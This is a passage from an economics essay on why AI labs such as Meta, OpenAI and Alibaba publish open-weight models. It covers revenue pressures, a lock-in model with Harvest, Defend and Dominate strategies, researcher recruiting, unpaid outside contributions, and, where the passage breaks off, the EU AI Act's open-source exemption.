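Meta is a better test because it changed its release policy several times while its main business stayed the same. Advertising brought in about 98% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Meta's higher spending in pursuit of AI payoff shakes investors*, and unlike Google and Microsoft, Meta had no cloud business.

Advertising is less closely tied to open models than chips are. An insurer that downloads a Meta model to sort claims doesn't buy more advertisements as a result. Cheap models may help people make more posts and videos for Meta's apps, and help advertisers make more advertisements, but Meta can offer them such tools without publishing any weights. The closest of Spolsky's cases to Meta's is AOL Time Warner, an entertainment company that paid for work on a free browser. He argued that it wanted browsers to stay free so that nobody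 could charge for access between the company and its audience.

Zuckerberg made a similar argument in his July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed models the way its apps depended on Apple's phones, and he expected outside developers to make Meta's own systems better and cheaper to run. He added that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue. At the same time, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model it had published, which is roughly what a company that only wanted to make a complement cheap would do.

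A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. Meta did so the following April, when it launched Muse Spark, the first of its new Muse models (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*), without releasing the weights.

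The advertising business doesn't explain the change. Meta's revenue grew 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and 26% again in the year after that. Its spending on AI, however, rose sharply:

| Third quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Growth over the previous year | 26% | 26% |
| Capital spending | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | −$2.1 billion |

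Free cash flow, the money left after a company pays for its operations and investments, fell by $12.7 billion. Capital spending rose by $15.5 billion, so the extra investment alone was enough to push free cash flow below zero. A company in this position has more reason to look for customers who will pay for its models.

Meta also began selling access to its models, which Zuckerberg had said in 2024 was not its business. On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Meta told investors that it was offering Muse Spark 1.1 through a new public API and adding sales channels. It later sold Muse Spark 1.2 in two versions. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists the cheaper one at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, for customers who let Meta train on their inputs and outputs. Meta gets neither money nor data from customers who run a downloaded model on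 their own machines.

In August 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can carry out tasks for its user. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published that month, Zuckerberg wrote that he planned to offer free versions and let people bid in an auction for additional computing. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, the model for the agent, which Faridi (2026) describes in *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* as part of an effort to earn subscription income outside advertising. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expected the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps.

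So far this is mostly a hope. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October, as Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, but 3.64 billion people used Meta's apps every day. The timing also fits poorly with a purely commercial explanation, because Zuckerberg became cautious about a year before Meta was selling Muse Spark through its API. The sales could explain his caution only if Meta was already planning them. He may have meant what he wrote about safety. Money better explains Meta's choice in October 2026 to publish one model and keep a stronger one for paying customers.

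### How Muse Spark 1.2 became an open model

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". That month, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune noted was then Meta's most advanced model on the market. If Meta had released those weights immediately, it would have been giving away the best model it sold, as the complement argument predicts.

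Meta released the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, which caused some confusion about which model they belonged to. Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3, and many observers suspected that the open model was a version of 1.3 damaged by additional safety training. Lambert thought it much more likely that Meta had given the extra training to Spark 1.2, lowering its score on the Artificial Analysis index by one point. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post from PyTorch, whose tools Meta recommends for customising the model, confirms in its title that it was 1.2. Meta therefore kept its promise, although the extra training means that the published weights differ from those it had been selling.

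By then Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Sixty-six days had passed since the essay, and Meta had released both Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, which Lambert ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on traditional benchmarks. In the essay, Zuckerberg had called even a two-month advantage over competitors "incredibly valuable". The delay gave Meta about that much of a lead over anyone building on its weights, though Meta may only have needed the time for safety training and tests. Either way, a company interested only in complements would also have published Muse Wonder's weights.

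Muse Spark Open was also behind the best free models. Lambert placed it above Z.ai's GLM 5.2 but below GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, both released about two months earlier or more. Publishing it should therefore have lost Meta few sales, but it should also have done little to make capable models cheaper, except for customers who avoid Chinese ones. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models better than the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection. If Meta still worried that a single competitor might control the models it needed, Chinese labs had already done much to prevent that, at no cost to Meta.

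The licence also fits the complement argument poorly. Lambert writes that the $20 million threshold in Meta's terms applies to a company's entire monthly revenue, and that model developers use such terms to get a share of what hosts earn by reselling access. Paying Meta raises a host's costs and probably its prices, so a company that wanted the price of models to fall to cost would not charge any host. The terms also apply to the model's outputs and to models derived from it. However, smaller companies can use the model for free, and Lambert expects Meta to act only against flagrant violations.

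Meta might still want to lower the price of a different complement, the chips it buys. Spolsky pointed out that software that runs on any machine makes hardware more of a commodity. Meta released Muse Spark Open with optimisations for AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia chips, including code that made it 3% faster overall on one AMD chip. If developers get used to running a popular model on several makes of chip, Nvidia may find it harder to charge high prices. That would help Meta, which expected to make $135 billion to $145 billion of capital investments in 2026. For this to work, the model has to be good enough for many people to use, but it doesn't have to be Meta's best.

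## How open models keep developers with one company

OpenAI earns nothing when someone runs gpt-oss on their own machine, but it may earn money from that person later. Developers who have spent months building on a company's free model may find its paid models easier to adopt than a rival's. This is a form of lock-in, in which using one supplier's products makes it harder or more expensive to switch to another's. Lock-in often comes from contracts or from products that only work together, so a file that anyone can copy and take elsewhere may seem an unlikely source of it.

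### What developers build around a model

Developers can move open weights from one host to another, but much of the work they do around a model doesn't transfer to a different model. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims has to write prompts, test them on old claims, connect the model to its records and learn which mistakes to watch for. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) reviews evidence that companies lose some of this work when they change models. One study it cites found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could alter which models performed best. Another found that small add-ons trained for one version of a model can work less well after that model is updated. The computing may cost very little. In a project on choosing headlines, a two-hour fine-tuning run on a small Llama model cost about $3, but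 the researchers rated the effort of putting the model into use as high.

Several features of gpt-oss could make OpenAI's paid models the easiest next step for developers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* page on GitHub warns that the models work correctly only with harmony, OpenAI's format for laying out prompts and replies. Their tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is an extension of the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Debuts gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* reports that the models support Structured Outputs, an OpenAI feature that makes replies fit a fixed data format. *Welcome GPT OSS* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's launch post, says they also work with software written for OpenAI's Responses API. A developer could therefore probably move a program from gpt-oss to a paid OpenAI model with few code changes. OpenAI also answers questions about gpt-oss in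 its existing developer forum, where *OpenAI's open weight models are here* announced a new category for them.

Most of these features also make it easier to leave. OpenAI published the tokenizer, and other companies can offer the same interface, as hosts of gpt-oss already do. A developer who can move a program to GPT-5 with a few changes can move it almost as easily to any rival model with a compatible interface. The remaining reason to stay is the developer's knowledge of how OpenAI's models behave, which is harder for rivals to copy.

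Gemma's original licence tied developers to Google more strongly. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, reports that its terms also applied to any model trained on Gemma's outputs. A company that used Gemma to write training examples for its own model would have stayed under Google's terms even after it stopped using Gemma. Foster adds that such licences are a fairly weak means of control, because the owner has to take action against anyone who breaks them. Google dropped this condition when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Prompts written for Gemma or Gemini may also suit the other, because Google distils Gemma from Gemini, but this is a guess.

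Developers also depend on whoever makes the next version because, as Foster notes, they can rarely build a successor themselves. Alibaba offers Qwen in many sizes, so according to theCUBE Research, developers can move from a small model on their own machine to a large hosted one without leaving the Qwen family. gpt-oss users have had no such path since the models were released in August 2025. To get something better, they have to pay OpenAI or try another company's free model.

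### A model of lock-in through learning

Xu and colleagues analyse these incentives with a mathematical model of three firms over two periods. In the first period, an incumbent developer chooses a fee and how open to make its AI model. A deployer, a company that builds an application on the AI model, then decides how much effort to put into adapting that model. In the second period, an entrant offers an equally capable alternative. Both developers set their terms, and the deployer chooses one developer's AI model and adapts it.

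The fee can be high or low, and the entrant always charges the low one. The fee covers a service that the developer runs, as when Alibaba hosts Qwen models in its cloud. Companies that download the weights and run the models themselves pay no fee, and the analysis excludes them.

Openness, written η, stands for everything the developer provides that makes adaptation easier, including weights, documents, tools and licence terms. Let *Q*₁ be the quality of the application in the first period, which in this model equals the amount that people use it. The deployer earns θ per unit of use and pays the fee *w*₁. Its cost of adapting the incumbent's AI model is

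*cQ*₁² / (1 + η₁),

where *c* sets the general level of costs. The deployer maximises its profit for the period by choosing

*Q*₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − *w*₁) / 2*c*.

Use therefore rises if the incumbent is more open or charges less. In the second period, the cost of reaching quality *Q*₂ depends on whether the deployer stays or switches:

- Staying with the incumbent costs *cQ*₂² / [(1 + *kQ*₁)(1 + η₂)].
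- Switching to the entrant costs *cQ*₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η̃₂)], where η̃₂ is the entrant's openness.

The number *k* measures how much the deployer learns about the incumbent's AI model by using it. The more the deployer uses the model in the first period, the easier it is to stay with the incumbent in the second. But the incumbent's earlier openness, η₁, also makes switching easier, because a deployer can reuse published tools and information with another developer's model. Xu and colleagues give the example of a DeepSeek model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The two share an architecture, and the same fine-tuning software supports both.

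Since nothing follows the second period, both developers are then as open as possible, and the incumbent has to match the entrant's low fee. The deployer stays if

*kQ*₁ ≥ η₁,

which means that its learning helps it at least as much as the incumbent's disclosures would help it switch. Combining this with the formula for *Q*₁ gives the highest openness at which the incumbent keeps the deployer:

η₁ = *k*(θ − *w*₁) / [2*c* − *k*(θ − *w*₁)].

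Stronger learning raises this limit. So does a lower first-period fee, because it leads to more use.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering:

- Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens fully and lets the deployer leave in the second period.
- Under Defend, it charges the high fee but limits its openness to keep the deployer.
- Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which leads to so much use and learning that it can be more open and still keep the deployer.

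One of the paper's examples sets θ at 5, *c* at 1, the two fees at 2.5 and 0.5, and the maximum openness at 1.5. Its formulas then give these results:

| Learning, *k* | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | First-period use | Incumbent's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.92 |
| 0.23 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 8.33 |
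| 0.24 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.17 | 4.89 | 8.56 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 9.49 |

When *k* is 0.10, the incumbent could keep the deployer at the high fee only by cutting openness to 0.14. Its total revenue would be 6.79, so it does better by opening fully and losing the deployer. Once *k* passes about 0.19, the deployer is worth keeping, and the incumbent cuts openness from 1.5 to 0.32. Openness then rises slowly with *k*, because stronger learning lets the incumbent disclose more without losing the deployer. When *k* reaches about 0.24, the incumbent gains more from extra use than it loses by cutting its fee, so it raises openness from 0.42 to 1.14.

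A very open developer may have given up on keeping its customers, or it may be confident that they will stay. Its fee helps show which, because a developer that has given up on keeping its customers charges as much as it can while it still has them.

### The openness trap

If a government requires full openness when *k* is 0.26, the incumbent's openness rises only slightly, from 1.41 to 1.5, but the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer. It therefore has no reason to charge a low fee and raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period use falls from 5.42 to 3.13. Second-period use rises slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1, because the entrant's AI model has become easier to adapt. Total welfare (the three firms' profits plus the benefit to users) falls by about 3%.

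Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. In their example, it happens only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value they consider. The same requirement would raise welfare if the incumbent had chosen Defend, and would change nothing under Harvest.

The trap also works only if what the deployer learns on one AI model is almost useless on others. In an extension, Xu and colleagues let some of the deployer's experience lower the cost of adapting the entrant's AI model. In the same example, the trap disappears once the strength of this transferable learning reaches about 0.005, and Dominate disappears at about 0.018. Both numbers are tiny compared with the values of *k* in the table. If engineers who learn to write good prompts for one model can use even a little of that skill on another, the company behind the first model may not be able to keep them by being cheap and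 open.

### Applying the model to a weaker free release

Xu and colleagues mention gpt-oss as one reason to treat openness as a strategic choice, but in their analysis, openness is the degree of disclosure for a single AI model. OpenAI instead published the weights of one model and kept a stronger one closed. Their analysis doesn't include a weaker second product, and they assume that the incumbent and the entrant are equally capable. They also leave out competing hosts, income from other products and deployers that plan ahead. Any conclusion about sub-frontier releases drawn from their analysis is therefore an inference.

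A weaker free model can create lock-in only if what developers learn from it helps them more with the same company's paid models than with a rival's. gpt-oss has enough in common with OpenAI's paid models to make this plausible. But if add-ons can stop working well after an update to a single model, experience with gpt-oss may not help much with GPT-6 Astra, which came out a year later.

To make money from these developers' loyalty, OpenAI also has to sell them another product later, because it doesn't host gpt-oss. If the low fee in Xu and colleagues' formulas is zero, the incumbent always chooses Harvest, because it earns nothing by keeping a customer who doesn't pay.

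Lock-in gives a lab a reason to publish a somewhat better model than it would if it only wanted to protect its sales. In the earlier market of 500 firms, publishing a model slightly better than the best free rival cost the lab 1,000. The lab would recover this if experience with the free model made each of the 100 firms with hard tasks willing to pay 10 more for the frontier model. Publishing the much stronger model that those firms valued at 70 would cost the lab 4,000, so each would have to be willing to pay 40 more. Unless lock-in is very strong, the lab should therefore stop well below its frontier. Even if lock-in is strong, the lab needs a clear gap between the two models so that developers have a reason to upgrade.

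The lab also has to attract developers who may already know another company's models. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen was the incumbent among free models. A company that had built on Qwen would have needed a reason to start again, so a model that only equalled Qwen might not have been enough. On Epoch's central estimates, gpt-oss-120b scored below Alibaba's best open model, although it was about half the size and so easier to run. If OpenAI mainly wanted to win over developers who used Qwen, it would probably have released a stronger model, or at least followed gpt-oss with regular new versions.

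### What the adoption figures count

Alibaba has been much more successful at getting developers to build on its models. In its August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on its site, meaning models made by modifying or converting Qwen models. That was 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, and Google's had 82,506. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. The total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the site's next report, so the pace seems to have hardly changed.

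Alibaba's own count was more than 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's, according to Rai's August report, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Alibaba may include models published elsewhere or use a broader definition. Rai also reported more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026, though it is unclear whether all three figures were measured the same way.

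Making a derivative may take very little work. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that the August count included 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of them. If Hugging Face counted all the conversions as derivatives, they made up nearly a fifth of Qwen's total. Converting a model's file takes far less knowledge of the model than adapting it to sort insurance claims, and someone who converts Qwen models can also convert a rival's.

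Downloads are even harder to interpret. Models with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and those above 100 billion for 1%. One small model from before 2026, which turns text into numbers for search, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That total almost certainly includes many repeat downloads, since automated systems can fetch the same file again and again. A company, meanwhile, may download a model once and use it for years on thousands of machines.

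Old models seem to keep their users. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face dated from 2022, and none from 2026. Developers may stay with an old model because switching is difficult, or because it still does a simple job well enough. The Hugging Face figures also exclude API use and private copies, and they don't measure companies' shares of the wider market.

Xu and colleagues warn that counts of derivatives can't show how strong lock-in is, because better models, related products and marketing can produce the same counts. They propose an experiment that would randomly assign similar teams different amounts of experience with one developer's model, then give them new tasks on either that model or a rival's, with the same quality target. If experienced teams spent much less than inexperienced ones to reach that target on the familiar model, but not on the rival's, this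 would be evidence of lock-in. The same experiment could test whether gpt-oss keeps developers with OpenAI if teams that had used it then worked with either GPT-5 or a rival's paid model.

### Do free users become customers?

There seem to be no public data on whether people who start with a company's open model later buy its closed ones. OpenAI would find this hard to measure because it doesn't see what people do with the weights they download. Most of its API customers were already using other companies' open models before gpt-oss, but this doesn't show that a free model led any of them to a paid one. These customers had chosen OpenAI's paid models when OpenAI had no recent open model.

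The OpenRouter data are only slightly more helpful. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet drew users mainly from older ones, which fits the idea that developers stay with models they know. But those users were already paying Anthropic, and they may have moved because the new version was better at the same price. Someone who chose gpt-oss to avoid paying OpenAI is much less likely to pay for GPT-6 Astra.

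Alibaba is probably the best place to look for this effect, because its cloud sells both hosting for open Qwen models and access to stronger closed ones. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen through this cloud to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa. A company there could start with a free model and later buy hosting or Qwen3-Max, and Alibaba could see the purchase. But it would be hard to tell whether the free model caused the sale, since the customer might simply have wanted Alibaba's cloud.

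### The case that open weights free customers

Supporters of open weights argue almost the opposite. Xu and colleagues recount that in July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations published a letter saying that open weights help customers avoid lock-in and keep control of the knowledge they build. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that technology companies don't want to hand their core abilities to an API they can't control. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likewise warned against relying on a single supplier. Both may be right, but they also have something to gain, since Hugging Face distributes open models and Microsoft rents out computers to run them.

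Open-weight models give developers more secure access than closed ones. A company that has downloaded gpt-oss can keep using it whatever OpenAI does, while customers of a closed model have to switch models when its owner retires it.

However, owning a copy of the weights doesn't make a company's prompts, tests and staff experience equally useful with another model. Xu and colleagues analyze this second kind of dependence, which a company can have even when it is completely free to leave. Open weights may even increase it, because a company can adapt an open model more deeply than one it reaches through an API.

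Shared tools make developers less dependent on one company. Xu and colleagues mention LlamaFactory, a fine-tuning program that works with more than 100 language models. 龙 cites a June 2026 report by the bank UBS, which found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. The report described sending different tasks to different models as a main way of saving money. A company that does this has to keep its software working with several suppliers, so dropping any one of them should be easier.

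Some of the dependence may also benefit other firms. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined 7,681 accepted code changes to llama.cpp, a free program for running open models on people's own machines. It found that independent contributors' share had fallen from about 65% in the early months to about 30% by 2026. Chipmakers had done much of the work to make the program run well on their own hardware, and the founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Since llama.cpp runs models from many developers, its users can replace gpt-oss with Qwen while still relying on Hugging Face for downloads and Nvidia for chips.

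Open weights also limit how much a lab can gain from any lock-in. A company that has built everything around gpt-oss may well find OpenAI's paid models the easiest to adopt, but it can also keep using gpt-oss for free. OpenAI therefore can't charge it more than the improvement over gpt-oss is worth, however expensive switching to a rival would be.

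## Recruiting researchers and gaining outside help

Lock-in benefits a lab only if people who use its free model later buy something, but a lab can also gain from people who never become customers. Researchers may prefer to work where others can use what they make, developers may think better of a company that gives them a good model, and outsiders may improve its tools or find faults in its models without pay. In February 2024, Zuckerberg mentioned all of these benefits when he told investors why Meta gave away its Llama models. He said in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024) that openness was popular with developers and researchers and "helps us recruit the best people".

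### Open work as a signal of skill

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) studied four projects, including Linux and the Apache web server, to understand why skilled programmers write free software without pay. Some programmers needed the software themselves. Good public work can also lead to job offers, investment and the respect of other programmers, and they call the prospect of these rewards the signalling incentive. It is stronger when more of the right people can see the work, when effort has more effect on the result, and when the result reveals more about the programmer's talent.

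Some Apache programmers benefited in this way, and companies such as IBM hired many of them. Hann and colleagues studied three Apache projects between 1998 and 2002. Contributors who reached a higher rank within Apache earned 13% to 27% more, depending on the rank, but those who only contributed more did not.

An open-weight model is a weaker signal of its developers' ability than open code. Anyone can look up a change to Apache and see who made it, whether it worked and how hard the problem was. The weights of gpt-oss don't show which of OpenAI's researchers did what. Employers can also judge a closed model by using it, so a researcher who worked on GPT-5 can point to something at least as impressive. A paper that names the researchers probably does more for their careers, and a lab can publish one without releasing the weights. Releasing them does let outsiders check the paper and build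 on it, which gives the work a larger audience.

Publicity also helps rivals decide whom to hire. Lerner and Tirole mention that Steve Jobs stopped crediting key programmers in Apple's products, partly because he feared competitors would poach them. Skills learned on open projects are easier to take elsewhere, too. A reputation for open models may therefore help a lab recruit researchers but make them harder to keep.

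### What scientists give up in order to publish

If researchers value openness, they should accept lower pay for it. Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers each postdoctoral biologist received. Offers from employers that gave scientists more freedom to take part in open science paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. Comparing salaries across firms wouldn't have shown this, because firms that allow publishing may hire better scientists, who could earn more anywhere.

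In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. Many cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. More able scientists wanted more money to give it up, because they cared about it more. A secretive firm can therefore hire people who don't mind secrecy without paying much extra, but it may end up with less able staff. The scientists were answering a survey, though, and might have chosen differently with real offers.

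Lerner and Tirole also cite research on drug companies. Those that encouraged their scientists to do basic research were substantially more productive than their competitors, apparently in part because top scientists wanted to work there.

This evidence comes from biology and medicine, and most of it concerns papers. An AI lab could satisfy much of the same desire by letting staff publish research without releasing model weights. Nobody seems to have estimated how much pay an AI researcher would give up to work on open-weight models.

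### What company leaders have said

Zuckerberg's 2024 statement is unusually direct, but he had reason to list many benefits because investors wanted to know how Meta gained from giving away expensive work. He put hiring third, after outside improvements to Meta's models and the advantages of setting an industry standard. Hiring was not among the reasons that *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported for Meta's return to open weights in August 2026.

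OpenAI's leaders have said less about hiring. In January 2025, when a Reddit user asked about releasing model weights, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that this wasn't its highest priority. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the whole answer on his blog. Altman seems to have been concerned about how people would judge OpenAI, but he didn't mention recruiting.

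That April, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained why the company planned to release an open model. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, he said developers and start-ups wanted to customise models, run them on their own machines and control their data. Again, he didn't mention hiring. This is only weak evidence against the motive, because companies rarely announce that they are releasing something to improve their image.

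### Hiring at Meta as its policy changed

If open weights matter a great deal to researchers, Meta should have found hiring harder when it moved away from them and easier when it came back. It still hired a new research team as it began to favour models it could keep proprietary, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by Jewish World Review. In July 2025 VentureBeat reported that Meta's pay packages for these hires were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in one case reportedly a billion.

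Stern's result suggests one explanation, that a company has to pay more when it becomes more secretive. But Meta was also trying to catch up with its rivals and would probably have had to pay a lot anyway. Its pay costs were still rising a year later. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), its finance chief attributed the growth that didn't come from severance to technical hires over the past year, particularly in AI.

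Individual researchers' moves don't closely follow Meta's policy on open weights either. Andrew Tulloch worked at Meta for 11 years, left for OpenAI and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. In 2025 he turned down a Meta package that could have been worth $1.5 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026). He returned to Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount, while the company was moving towards closed models. In September 2026, a month after Meta returned to open weights, he announced that he was leaving.

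*AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta had launched its new open models and its Muse assistant. He may have wanted to see the models released, but he may equally have stayed for the assistant or just to finish the job.

Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, moved from OpenAI to Meta in August 2026. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported the move two weeks after Zuckerberg published his essay on open models. A third co-founder, Barret Zoph, left OpenAI the same month but went to Google, which keeps its Gemini models closed. A few famous researchers' moves can't settle whether open models help labs recruit. Better evidence would be the share of job offers that researchers accepted at each lab before and after it changed its release policy, but the labs don't seem to publish this.

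### Anthropic and very large pay packages

A lab can recruit well without releasing open weights. Anthropic publishes no weights, yet it makes some of the world's best models, so it has evidently been able to hire the people it needs. Open weights might still help a lab that has less to offer researchers in other ways.

Meta was still known for its open Llama models in 2025, but they weren't enough to win over some of the researchers it tried to recruit. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* describes a set of offers from Meta that nobody had accepted, and suggests that researchers sensed a lack of vision. Zuckerberg reportedly told recruits that a self-improving AI would get very good at recommending Reels, Meta's short videos.

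Open weights may deter some researchers from joining a lab. 杨 reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 over fears that the company and its competitors were racing to build something they might be unable to control. Someone with that worry might well object to an employer publishing weights it can never recall. The same kind of release could therefore help Meta recruit but make recruiting harder for Anthropic.

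Openness may still affect recruiting when pay packages are this large, depending on how researchers value it. Many of Meta's offers in 2025 were between $1 million and $1.4 million, according to Techyes, which repeats a report by The Verge. If a researcher would accept 10% less to work on open models, the lab would save $120,000 on a package of $1.2 million. With a thousand such researchers it would save $120 million, less than 0.1% of what Meta expected to invest in 2026. If openness is instead worth a fixed $100,000 to each researcher, it could determine which of two similar ordinary offers a researcher accepts, but it would make no difference to an offer of $1 billion.

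Very rich researchers may also care less about extra money. Techyes adds that some who turned Meta down could already afford to retire, so only a broader mission could win them over. Openness could be part of such a mission, and attracting even one exceptional researcher might be worth far more to a lab than the savings on salaries. But there is little evidence that openness often attracts researchers in this way.

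### Reputation and the best open model

A good release can improve a lab's standing among developers and researchers even if the lab hires none of them. Lerner and Tirole point out that programmers prefer projects that attract many other programmers, because more people will see their work. A project can flourish because people expect it to, while a similar one gets no attention. If the same is true of models, one slightly better than its open rivals may get most of the attention. It doesn't have to match the best closed models, because people who want weights can't download those.

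An open model competes with others of similar size. A developer with one graphics chip compares models that fit on it, and someone with a laptop chooses among much smaller ones. A lab can therefore earn a good reputation by leading one size class, even if a much larger open model is better.

In the earlier example of a market with 500 firms, releasing a model slightly better than the best free rival cost the lab 1,000, and releasing a much better one cost 4,000. The larger lead would probably last longer, since rivals would need more time to catch up, but either release would make the lab the leader. A lab interested mainly in reputation should therefore release a model only slightly better than the best open rival, and release another when a competitor overtakes it.

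A lab that cares about its reputation has a reason not to publish a mediocre model, even if doing so wouldn't threaten its sales. Zuckerberg seems to have understood the value of leading. Willison (2025) records him saying in January 2025 that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead". According to the Bloomberg article, the Llama family ended up disappointing Silicon Valley.

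A company that has fallen behind has more reputation to gain from an open release and fewer sales to lose. Lerner and Tirole similarly thought that software companies were most tempted to publish their code when they were too small to compete or lagging badly. Nolan suggests that Meta's return to open weights may have been partly an attempt to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

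OpenAI was not behind in August 2025, but it had little recent standing among users of open models. The day it released gpt-oss, Willison published a post titled "OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good". If OpenAI mainly wanted to answer the criticism Altman had accepted in January, one well-received release may have been enough.

### Unpaid work by outsiders

Zuckerberg expected outsiders to make Meta's models safer as well as cheaper to run. In July 2023, he said many of the outsiders' improvements would be in safety and security, because more people examine open software and can find fixes, according to Tech Brew's *Meta is taking a different approach to the AI race* (2023).

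Publishing something doesn't guarantee outside help. In 1998 Netscape released part of its browser's code under the name Mozilla, and outside developers made only about two dozen contributions in the first year. Lerner and Tirole mainly blame the code, whose parts were so entangled that people couldn't easily work on one without dealing with others. Programmers also had reason to distrust Netscape, which at first wanted the right to put their work into a proprietary product.

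Weights are even harder to divide up than Netscape's code, because training adjusts them all together. An outsider usually can't correct one faulty part and send it back. Outsiders can improve a copy by fine-tuning it, but the lab then has to work out why the copy is better and repeat the improvement in its own training. They can more easily help with the software around a model, or convert the model to run on ordinary computers, as they have done with Qwen.

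A few outside contributors may do most of the useful work on an open model. Lerner and Tirole cite an analysis of 25 million lines of open-source code, which found that a tenth of the contributors had written 72% of it and more than three-quarters had contributed only once. If open models are similar, a lab gains more from attracting a few very able outsiders than from many downloads. It can also judge their work before offering them a job, although its rivals can do the same.

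Outsiders also choose their own tasks. Lerner and Tirole expected people who want to show their skill to prefer work that other programmers notice, such as operating systems, over technical support or easy-to-use interfaces. Making a model run twice as fast on a cheap chip would impress other engineers, but testing whether it gives bad advice in some specialised job probably wouldn't. Outsiders may still report the faults they come across, and a lab can use these reports to avoid the same faults in its next model. In free software, about five people reported errors for every one who contributed code.

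Foster describes openness as a way for AI companies to outsource parts of their production, and cites critics who say private companies profit from free labour. Nobody seems to have measured how much outside work on Llama, gpt-oss or Gemma has benefited the company that released the model. Competitors can also use most of the results.

OpenAI may have given up some of this benefit to protect its secrets. If Patel was right about the architecture of gpt-oss, outsiders' improvements to gpt-oss would help OpenAI's paid models only where the designs overlap. To get more useful help, OpenAI would have to publish a model built more like the ones it sells, though that model could be much less capable.

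## Gaining political standing and favourable rules

Labs also care what governments think of them, because officials can decide what a company has to disclose about its models, when it may sell them and how freely Chinese rivals can compete. A lab might publish a model to qualify for the lighter rules that some laws set for open models, or to win goodwill that helps it in arguments over other rules. Goodwill is much harder to measure than the legal benefits, which anyone can look up.

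### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The exemption for open-source models, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53* and the FAQ, lifts only some of the duties:

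| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
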